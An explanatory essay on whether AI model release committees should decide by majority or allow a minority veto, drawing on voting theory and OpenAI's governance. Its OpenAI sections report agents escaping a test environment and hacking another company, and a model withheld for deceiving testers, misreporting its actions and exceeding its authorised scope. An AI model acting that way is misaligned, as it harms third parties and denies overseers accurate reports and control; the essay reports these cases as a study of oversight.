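# Majority Vote or Minority Veto in Safety Approval Decisions

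## What is a safety approval decision, and which rules can settle it?

A safety approval is a decision that something may go ahead because the people responsible judge its risks acceptable. Drug regulators make such decisions about medicines, ethics boards about experiments on human subjects, and companies about the artificial intelligence (AI) models they build. Often a committee decides, because no single person knows enough about every way the thing could do harm. The committee needs a rule for when its members disagree. It can let the majority decide, or it can let a minority, perhaps only one member, block the approval.

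An imaginary committee of seven decides whether a company may release an AI model to people outside the company. Four members are specialists, one each in biological weapons, cybersecurity, testing what models can do, and how models behave when they act without supervision. The other three are an engineer who runs the company's existing services, a lawyer, and an outsider who speaks for the public. Actual companies' procedures differ, but the task is plausible. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) includes overseeing model releases among the jobs a company could give such a body, and counts the release decision among the most important points at which to intervene to reduce risk.

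### The default and the two errors

Before anyone votes, the rules must set a default, which is what happens if the committee reaches no decision. For the committee of seven, the default is that the model stays unreleased. A company could instead release the model on a set date unless the committee stops it. The choice of default matters most when members are divided, absent or undecided, because the default needs no votes to take effect.

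The committee can err by approving an unsafe model (a wrongful approval) or by stopping a safe one (a wrongful block). Here, "unsafe" means that the model's risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, is higher than is acceptable. Two members who interpret the same test results in the same way may therefore still vote differently if one tolerates more risk than the other.

The two errors need not be equally bad. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, weight them separately. In their analysis, a group chooses between a reform and the status quo. A member who shares the group's aims loses *c*, a number between 0 and 1, if the group adopts a bad reform, and 1 − *c* if it rejects a good one, so a more cautious member has a higher *c*. Suppose the reform is the release of a model, and a member thinks the model is unsafe with probability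 *p*. Her expected loss is *p* × *c* from approval and (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*) from a block, so approval is better only when *p* is below 1 − *c*. If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, *c* is 0.9, and she should approve only if *p* is below 10 per cent. She may therefore vote no even if she thinks the model is probably safe.

These weights apply to a single decision with no later round, but a real committee can correct some of its errors. If it wrongly blocks a model, it can approve it a month later, and users lose a month's use. How far a wrongful approval can be corrected depends on how the company released the model. If customers reach it through an interface to the company's own computers, the company can cut off access, though this doesn't undo harm already done. If the company published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other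 people will have copies that no later vote can recall. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for example when the blocked model would have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals used it.

### One scale of quotas

On a yes-or-no question, majority rule and the veto differ only in their quota, the number of votes needed for approval. If approval needs *k* votes out of seven, any 8 − *k* members can block it by withholding theirs.

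| Votes needed to approve | Members who can block together | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | Majority rule |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | Veto for any three members |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | Veto for any two members |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | Unanimity, or a veto for each member |

A minority veto is a rule under which fewer than half of the members can prevent approval. On this seven-member committee, that means any rule requiring at least five votes to approve. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (Kondratev and Nesterov, 2019) uses a similar measure for elections with several candidates. It defines a rule's veto power by the smallest share of voters who can keep their least-liked candidates from winning. On the committee, that share falls from four sevenths under majority rule to one seventh under unanimity.

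With seven members, approving and blocking take the same number of people only when the quota is four. Any higher quota gives an advantage to the side that wants the default outcome. For example, if a release needs six of seven votes, two members who oppose it defeat five who favour it.

### Abstention, and two meanings of unanimity

The last row of the table equates unanimity with a veto for each member, which is correct only if an abstention counts as a failure to approve. People use "unanimity" both for a rule that requires every member to vote yes and for a rule that requires only that nobody vote no. Suppose six of the seven members approve and the lawyer abstains because she does not feel able to judge a biological risk. Her abstention blocks the model's release under the first rule but not under the second.

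The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote, uses the no-objection version. When the treaties require unanimity, a minister who attends and abstains does not block the act (European Union, 2016). The United Nations Security Council moved to this version in practice without changing the text of its rule. It has fifteen members, and the UN Charter requires nine votes for a resolution on a matter of substance, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). On a literal reading, as Bouton and colleagues point out, a permanent member vetoes a resolution by abstaining. Tom Connally, an American senator and UN delegate, complained in 1946 that a great power would have to either vote for a measure it did not entirely approve or block it. The Security Council came to stop counting such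 abstentions as vetoes. By one count, it adopted 300 of its 1,068 resolutions between 1946 and 1997 without the explicit support of all five permanent members, and in December 1973 it adopted one on which all five abstained.

If abstentions don't block a proposal, the rule also needs a minimum number of yes votes. Otherwise, one yes and six abstentions would be enough to release a model. The Security Council's minimum is nine. Bouton and colleagues generalise this arrangement as a *k*-veto rule: each member may consent, dissent or veto, and the proposal passes if at least *k* members consent and nobody vetoes. If *k* is four in the committee of seven, a release that four members support and three dissent from goes ahead, but one that six support and one vetoes does not. Every member can block a release, but can also record a doubt without blocking it. Bouton and colleagues also sketch a version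 in which a proposal with majority support fails only if the number of vetoes exceeds a chosen limit, though they only conjecture that it would share the merits of their main rule.

Abstention also affects majority rule. If three members approve, two oppose and two abstain, the release has a majority of the votes cast but not the four votes needed for a majority of all seven members. Schuett and colleagues note that a board can calculate its majority from its whole membership or from the members present, and that Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, uses the members present. They add that a board must set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to be valid. On the committee of seven, quotas refer to the whole membership, so absence and abstention both count against release.

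### Who objects, on what grounds, and for how long

A quota fixes how many members must approve. Much of the practical difference between one veto and another lies elsewhere.

A designated veto belongs to a named member or office, usually within its own field. The committee might require four approvals and, for any model with worrying results in biology, require that one of them come from the specialist in biological weapons. She could then block a release even if it had six votes in favor, while the lawyer could not block one alone. The permanent members of the Security Council also hold designated vetoes, but theirs are based on sovereignty and the need for great powers to enforce the Council's decisions, rather than on expertise.

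A reasoned veto counts only if the objector states grounds that meet a set standard. European Union governments have something close to it in foreign policy. Where the Council could decide by a qualified majority, one government can prevent the vote by declaring that it opposes the measure for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Under a light standard, an admissibility test, the objection must have the required form and subject, for example by naming a specific harm and pointing to a test result. Under a heavier one, a merits test, the objection must be right, and whoever applies the test gains the power to reject the objection. A duty to give reasons does not amount to a veto. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), World Trade Organization members who object to a dispute panel's report must supply written reasons at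 least ten days before the meeting that considers it, but an objection does not block the report, however well argued it is.

With a suspensive veto, an objection delays approval for a fixed time or until a further review, and then lapses. For example, the cybersecurity member could hold a release for thirty days while outside testers try to reproduce a flaw she found. After that, four votes would again be enough. Schuett and colleagues mention that a company might grant a power to delay deployment where it would not grant a full veto.

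The strength of any of these vetoes depends on the override, a decision by a higher or larger body to approve despite an objection. One arrangement that Schuett and colleagues describe would let a company's directors override its ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. An objector gains little more than a second look if the directors can override her the same afternoon without giving reasons, but she has close to an absolute veto if they must vote unanimously. These forms of veto can also be combined. For example, a designated member may have to give reasons for her objection, and it may lapse after a month unless a review upholds it.

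### Approving and halting

A veto makes it harder to pass whatever the committee is voting on, whether that is releasing a model or withdrawing one. Suppose that releasing a model takes six votes of seven. Five members are in favour and two object, so the model is not released. A year later the model is in use, and the committee votes under the same quota on whether to withdraw it. Five members now think it dangerous and two do not, so it stays in use. A committee that requires unanimity for every decision will be slow both to release models and to withdraw them. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction, but inaction is cautious only if the default is cautious, and when a board's sole power is to stop launches, inaction lets the launch proceed.

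Negotiators have used this fact to remove vetoes while keeping the voting rule. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the WTO, members adopted dispute rulings by consensus, so a single objection could block one. Under the WTO rules of 1994, members adopt a panel's report unless one of the parties appeals or there is a consensus *not* to adopt it. A country that wants to block the report must now persuade every other member, including the country that won the case. Members still decide by consensus, but a lone objector has lost almost all of her power because reports are now adopted by default.

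The Security Council did much the same with Iran. Under its resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear agreement, if a party to the agreement reported a significant breach, the Council had to vote within thirty days on whether relief from UN sanctions should *continue*. In September 2025, four members voted in favour, nine voted against and two abstained, as Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. The draft lacked the nine votes it needed, and its failure automatically restored the old sanctions. Russia and China were among the four in favour. Either could have vetoed a proposal to reimpose sanctions, but a veto could not pass a draft to continue relief. A company could apply the same rule to model releases by letting each approval expire after six months unless the committee renewed it. Members who could have blocked the release would then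 be able to block its continuation.

A rule can also make approval easier than refusal. In the United States, institutional review boards examine research on human subjects. For certain studies of no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to approved studies, the chair or an experienced member may act for the whole board. The federal regulation in the eCFR lets that reviewer approve the research but not disapprove it. Under guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, only the convened board can refuse. This reverses the single-member veto, because one member can approve the research alone but cannot block it. The rule applies to studies in which a wrongful approval is likely to do little damage.

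### Advising and deciding

A quota has its full effect only if the committee's vote is binding. The advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hold hearings, review issues and make recommendations, but the FDA's Commissioner has sole discretion over what the agency then does, under the regulation in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee* (2025). The Commissioner can therefore reject a unanimous recommendation or be persuaded by a single dissenter. If the committee of seven only advised a chief executive, a clear account of who was worried and why would matter more than the difference between five votes and six.

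The two roles can be hard to tell apart inside a company. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of an internal ethics board legally binding. A separate body can have a contract that obliges the company to comply, but if the company releases the model anyway, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Advisers without formal power can publish their objection or resign, which sometimes does a company more harm than that liability. The seven members in the example do decide, because the company does not release the model without their approval.

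Which rule the committee should use depends on three theoretical questions and one empirical one. The first, about minority rights, is whether equality among the members requires majority rule, and whom a veto would protect, given that most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no seat on the committee. The second is whether an approval is legitimate when four members vote for release and three others, no less competent, believe that the four have their facts wrong. The third is whether a good argument from one member should ever outweigh six votes. The empirical question is how often each rule leads to wrongful approvals and wrongful blocks once members have adapted what they say and how they vote to the rule.

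## Who can stop a release at AI companies today?

At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the nearest equivalent to the imaginary committee of seven is the Safety Advisory Group, but unlike the committee, it does not have the final say on a release. The group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, assesses how dangerous a new model is and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, sets out this division of powers.

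### How a release reaches the chief executive

The framework covers harm on a very large scale, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI commits to not releasing it without adequate safeguards. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs adequate safeguards even during development.

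Before a release, staff run automated tests and report the results to the advisory group. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a deeper study, which may involve outside experts. It also receives a report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain with them in place. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and suggest changes. OpenAI's announcement of the policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the group's conclusion as guidance that goes to the company's leadership for a final decision.

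In terms of quotas, a release at OpenAI needs only the chief executive's vote, so it could go ahead even if every adviser opposed it. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the advisory group's participation, so the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot hold up a release by never finishing its review. By contrast, a model stays unreleased if the committee of seven does not act.

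OpenAI's framework sets no voting rule for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). It doesn't specify the number of members, a quorum or a required majority, only that the chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". This could mean that the chair steps in when members are deadlocked, or that the chair decides and the others advise. On the second reading, the chair could issue a recommendation in the group's name even if most members disagreed with it.

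Leadership appoints the chair and the members for one-year terms, and can reappoint them. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, published the same day as the framework, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the rotation was meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Members also owe their places to the executive whose plans they assess. A member who wants to be reappointed has some reason to save her objections for the worst cases, though this is an inference from the rules and not a finding about any member.

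The group does decide some questions itself. It approves the accounts of how each ability could lead to harm, and it makes the final determination when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If it finds that a model has reached the High level, the framework requires safeguards. A chief executive who released the model without them would be going against the company's published policy as well as the advisers' opinion. But leadership is also responsible for "accepting any residual risks", so it can decide that the safeguards are good enough even when the group has concluded that they aren't.

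### What the board can do

The board of directors sits above the chief executive and may reverse a decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it announced that the committee could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. This power is closer to a veto than any the advisory group has.

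| Person or body at OpenAI | Role in a release | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the model and makes a recommendation | None |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Reviews decisions | Can delay until the model meets safety criteria |
| Board of directors | Oversees the chief executive | Can reverse the decision |

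The board's power depends partly on timing. The framework sets no waiting period between the chief executive's decision and the release, so directors who learn of a problem late may have to withdraw a model that customers are already using. It also doesn't specify how many directors must agree to reverse a decision. A director who can impose a delay alone holds a single-member veto, but if the committee acts by majority, she has to persuade her colleagues first, and the advisory group's report may be most of her evidence.

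What the report contains therefore matters. OpenAI commits to documenting the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. But the framework does not require the group to record dissent or the reasons for it. Suppose four of seven advisers think a model's safeguards are adequate, and the other three, including the cybersecurity specialist, do not. The group could report a single conclusion with a single set of reasons, and the chief executive and directors might never learn that the member who knew most about the danger had opposed the release.

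### Safety reviews before release

A rule about releases does not cover the dangers a model poses before its release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had not released the model responsible, so even a unanimity rule for releases would have made no difference. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

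The following month, early tests of Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing for release, were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August it said that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin.

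Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, less than a month after its first warning. A threshold can require adequate safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether they are adequate, within weeks and under commercial pressure.

By November OpenAI could stop a model at more points. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post the company published on 18 November, describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In the research stage OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest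 models try to break out. If such a review had been required before the July tests, someone would at least have had to approve the conditions under which the agents ran.

The post is less definite about who gives that approval. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group is responsible for reviewing every release that the framework covers. "May" could mean only that routine research steps do not need senior attention, or it could let staff choose which decisions the group sees. Even an absolute veto would be of little use to an adviser who never saw the decisions that would worry her. The appendix on decision-making is part of the document that OpenAI committed to rewriting, so the powers it describes are those of April 2025 and may not last.

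### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous version, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

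CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. Astra was less lazy than earlier models but fell short on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. Competent people could disagree about whether these results meant the model was ready.

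It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI disagreed or who made the decision. Jain's statement and the November post both present it as the company's. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee would have decided, perhaps on the group's advice, but the directors could also have stepped in. The framework may not have governed the case, because the faults Jain described are not among the three abilities it tracks. However, it does require safeguards against misbehaviour by models that reach certain levels of capability.

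Jain's position shows how quickly the people in these roles change. Jain took over temporarily when the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. Earlier influence is valuable if it prevents a bad model from being built, but one executive now answers for both the progress of research and the objections to it.

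The decision shows that a company with one final decision-maker can give up a launch it wanted. It is much weaker evidence about the value of a veto, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether leadership and its advisers disagreed. We would learn more from a case in which the advisory group opposed a release that the chief executive favoured.

### Dissent and the dismissals of October 2026

Advisers learn of many dangers from staff who have no vote. The framework lets any OpenAI employee report a possible breach, and the company promises to investigate. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers from its safety teams, and the company and the researchers disagree about what the dismissals mean for anyone who might raise a concern.

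The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had let outside researchers examine its internal records of the breach, including staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Korbak, the company's main technical contact with METR, wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believes he was really fired because he had warned for months that the company was losing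 its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang wrote that remaining staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They largely agreed with the three researchers on the substance, accepting that AI developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models, and promised to continue working with outside assessors.

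The published statements do not show who is right. OpenAI did not want to argue the details in public, so outsiders cannot compare the alleged violations with the work the researchers say they were doing. The researchers feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with the organisation. They also feared that colleagues would stop raising concerns, which is harder to check because unraised concerns leave no record.

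The dispute is over what the researchers told outsiders, and neither side describes it as a fight over a release vote. But it affects what a vote can achieve, because voting members can act only on what they hear. The three researchers addressed their letter to the board, its Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. If staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly, a member of one of these bodies who has a veto may never learn of a problem that would lead her to use it.

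### What outside evaluators may do

Outsiders do not depend on the company for a career, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave some of them more access. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that six technology companies joined the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor or committee set up under it can stop a release only if the company gives it that power.

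Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives outside evaluators the most access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto these findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise the redactions in public without revealing what it had to remove.

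The reported terms concern access and publication. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but METR gains no vote or veto over whether Anthropic releases a model. Other evaluators get weaker terms. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish their findings, including alarming ones. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

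According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Both know the institution from the inside, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, while METR works under an agreement with the company it examines. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Still, NDTV reports that experts have questioned the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

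OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

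Apollo's terms with OpenAI also affect who can learn of an employee's dissent. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical review of the agreements by the blogger thezvi, describes these terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored her warning, Apollo could not publish this on her word alone, but it could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, which might prompt a director to ask questions.

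In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators the same access as an employee. thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of that. OpenAI calls them a first phase, with longer engagements inside the company to follow. Even then, evaluators would inform decisions but have no part in making them. Publishing a report can still hurt a company that ignores a warning, provided the report appears early enough. Apollo's team is due to work at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first warning about it.

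### One accountable decision-maker, or several

The framework's provisions suggest why OpenAI leaves the decision to one person, though the company does not argue for this at length. The ban on filibusters prevents advisers from stopping a release by delay. A fast-track procedure lets the group's chair and the company's leadership respond immediately when a severe risk develops quickly, which a divided committee might fail to do. OpenAI also presents clear roles and responsibilities as a way to make itself accountable. If one named executive accepts the remaining risk, the board knows whom to question and replace, whereas seven people with one vote each can all blame one another.

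Speed is a strong reason to let one person halt a model, but a weaker reason to let one person approve it. A company could let a single executive withdraw a dangerous model within the hour and still require several people to agree to any release. The argument from accountability depends on whether the board would learn of a bad decision in time and act on it.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jasper Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI credit for withholding the model but thinks that no private company should make such a choice, because companies profit from having the best model on the market. He reports that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. He expects the temptation to release to be even greater for companies that are behind, and he counts Google, Meta and SpaceXAI among them. He proposes regulation in which governments assess models and decide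 whether they are safe enough to release.

OpenAI's framework partly supports his worry about competition. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. However, the people judging whether the change meaningfully increases risk would work for OpenAI, which would be losing customers to the rival.

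A less drastic change would keep the decision inside the company but take it away from one person. OpenAI could adopt the override rule that Schuett and colleagues describe, under which directors can overrule an ethics board only with a majority that matches the board's. The advisory group would then have to count its members' votes, and a chief executive who disagreed with the result would need to persuade the directors. Because an internal board's decisions are hard to make legally binding, the arrangement would depend largely on the directors' willingness to respect it.

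Both proposals would still need a voting rule. Government experts would disagree about some models, as company advisers do. An advisory group with real power would have to decide whether four of its seven members could approve a release over the objections of the other three.

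## Does fairness among members require majority rule?

If approval takes six votes of seven, two members can block a release that the other five support. The five could complain that the rule gives their judgement less weight than that of the other two. Many political theorists would agree, because they hold that people who disagree but must decide together treat each other as equals only when the majority decides. But these theorists had citizens and legislators in mind, and a safety committee consists of appointed experts.

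### May's theorem

The mathematician Kenneth May gave this view its most exact form in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Under simple majority rule, the option with more votes wins, and equal numbers produce a tie. May proved that this is the only rule for votes between two options that meets four conditions.

The rule must give a result for every combination of votes, which May called decisiveness. The result must not depend on who cast which vote (anonymity), so if the lawyer and the engineer swap votes, the outcome stays the same. The rule must not favour either option (neutrality), so if every member reverses her vote, the outcome reverses too. It must also have positive responsiveness, meaning that a single vote can break a tie and that gaining support never makes an option lose.

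Hansen (2009) goes through the short proof step by step in slides that share the paper's title. Anonymity means that only the numbers of votes for and against can matter. Suppose three members vote for release, three vote against and the lawyer abstains. If the rule approved the release, neutrality would require it to block the release once all six voters reversed their votes. But the count would still be three to three, and the same count can't produce both results, so the vote must be a tie. If the lawyer now votes yes, positive responsiveness turns the tie into an approval, and the result stays an approval if more members switch to yes. By the same reasoning, a majority against release must block it.

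A minority veto breaks neutrality. Under a six-vote quota, a release fails if five members vote for it and two against, and it would still fail if every member reversed her vote. The other three conditions still hold, as Hansen shows for a two-thirds rule. Even unanimity is anonymous, because every member has the same veto. A designated veto breaks anonymity as well. If the specialist in biological weapons votes no and the other six vote yes, the release fails, but if she swaps votes with the lawyer, it goes ahead.

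Unless everyone votes, the committee's majority rule isn't neutral either, because abstentions count against release. With two abstentions, a vote of three to two blocks the model even if the three favor release.

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, prove that no rule can be neutral, give minorities a veto and settle every vote in which one side outnumbers the other, though a rule can have any two of these properties. A committee could keep neutrality and the veto by requiring six votes to approve a model and six to reject it, and treating any other result as undecided. But an undecided model stays unreleased, which is what the objectors wanted. Goodin and List quote the political scientist Douglas Rae, who challenged readers to find a way of postponing a decision on the legality of abortion that they could explain to a pregnant woman.

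One solution is to add a third outcome. In Goodin and List's example, the state licenses a mild drug if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug works, bans it if it is 90 per cent certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval. A safety committee could similarly allow release to a few vetted users when neither side has six votes. Another solution is to hand the question to a separate body, much as a lower court's judgment stands when an appeals court splits evenly. After a five-to-two vote, the company's directors would then decide the question with no presumption either way.

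### How often a member loses

May's conditions concern how a rule treats people and options. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, asked instead which rule a member should want for herself before she knows what the committee will vote on. A member is defeated when she supports a proposal that fails or opposes one that passes. Rae assumed that each member is as likely to be for a proposal as against it, that members vote independently, and that a member minds both kinds of defeat equally. Under these assumptions, she should prefer majority rule because it gives her the lowest chance of defeat. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, supplied the general proof.

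Rae's method can be applied to the committee of seven, whose members can vote yes or no in 128 ways, all equally likely under his assumptions. The table counts the ways in which a given member loses. Rae leaves out the case in which everyone votes no, but this doesn't change the counts because nobody loses in that case.

| Votes needed to approve | She supports a release that fails | She opposes a release that passes | All defeats |
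|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| 5 of 7 | 42 | 7 | 49 |
| 6 of 7 | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 of 7 | 63 | 0 | 63 |

A member loses about a third of the time under majority rule and almost half the time under unanimity. Unanimity lets her veto every release she opposes, but her colleagues veto most of the releases she supports.

The result depends on her minding both defeats equally. Rae noted that a conservative would probably mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability. In the table, raising the quota from four votes to five adds 20 unwanted blocks and removes 15 unwanted releases, so she should prefer five votes if an unwanted release is more than one and a third times as bad for her as an unwanted block. She should prefer six votes to five if it is more than two and a half times as bad, and unanimity if it is more than six times as bad. At the nine-to-one ratio in the earlier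 example, she would choose unanimity.

These thresholds are reliable only if their assumptions hold. Seven specialists who read the same test results won't vote independently, and nearly everyone may support most of the models that reach the committee. Goodin and List add that the theorem requires a group without factions, in which any two people are as likely to vote differently as to vote the same way.

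The size of a quota also doesn't show how much weight each side gets. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, in large elections where voting is voluntary and takes effort, a two-thirds rule in effect gives the favoured side's preferences four times as much weight as the other side's. That figure doesn't transfer to committees, whose members are expected to vote, but it shows that a modest-looking quota can hide a large bias.

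### Equal respect for judgement

Neither theorem explains why members should care so much about equality. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, offered a reason in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Citizens disagree in good faith about justice and rights, and still have to act together. Majority decision lets them do so without anyone having to give up her opinion or pretend to agree. It gives each person's view as much weight as possible without giving it more than anyone else's. Tossing a coin would also treat citizens equally, but it would ignore their opinions. Under a veto, one opinion against a proposal outweighs any number in favour.

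Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, defends majority rule on similar grounds. She argues that a supermajority rule (one requiring more than a simple majority) weighs people's judgements unequally and so fails to treat them with equal respect. In a democracy, people should presume that their fellow citizens' judgements are as good as their own, whether about the common good or a citizen's own interests. Her argument could therefore extend to a committee whose members vote on whether something is safe and have no personal interest in the answer.

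The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that majority rule is an equal procedure because it is anonymous and neutral, even though some people get what they want and others don't. In a later book, *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that such a procedure is valuable because it gives people a form of equality that they can all see. People are fallible and tend to confuse their own interests with everyone's, so they will always dispute whether a particular outcome treats them as equals. On the committee, a member who loses by four votes to three can at least check that her vote counted as much as anyone else's.

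### The advantage of the status quo

When a supermajority rule stops a proposal, the existing arrangement continues even if few people support it. In 2005, voters in British Columbia considered a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had designed. Schwartzberg recounts that it won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7 per cent of the vote across the province. The government required 60 per cent to adopt the new system but not to keep the old one, so the old system survived with the support of 42.3 per cent of voters.

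Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules favour the judgements of people who are content with the status quo, and help powerful groups to block redistribution. McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule maximises people's ability to overturn an outcome that is bad for them. Under majority rule, a group that does badly from the present arrangement needs only enough allies to make up more than half the votes, whereas a higher quota forces it to win over some of the people who benefit from that arrangement.

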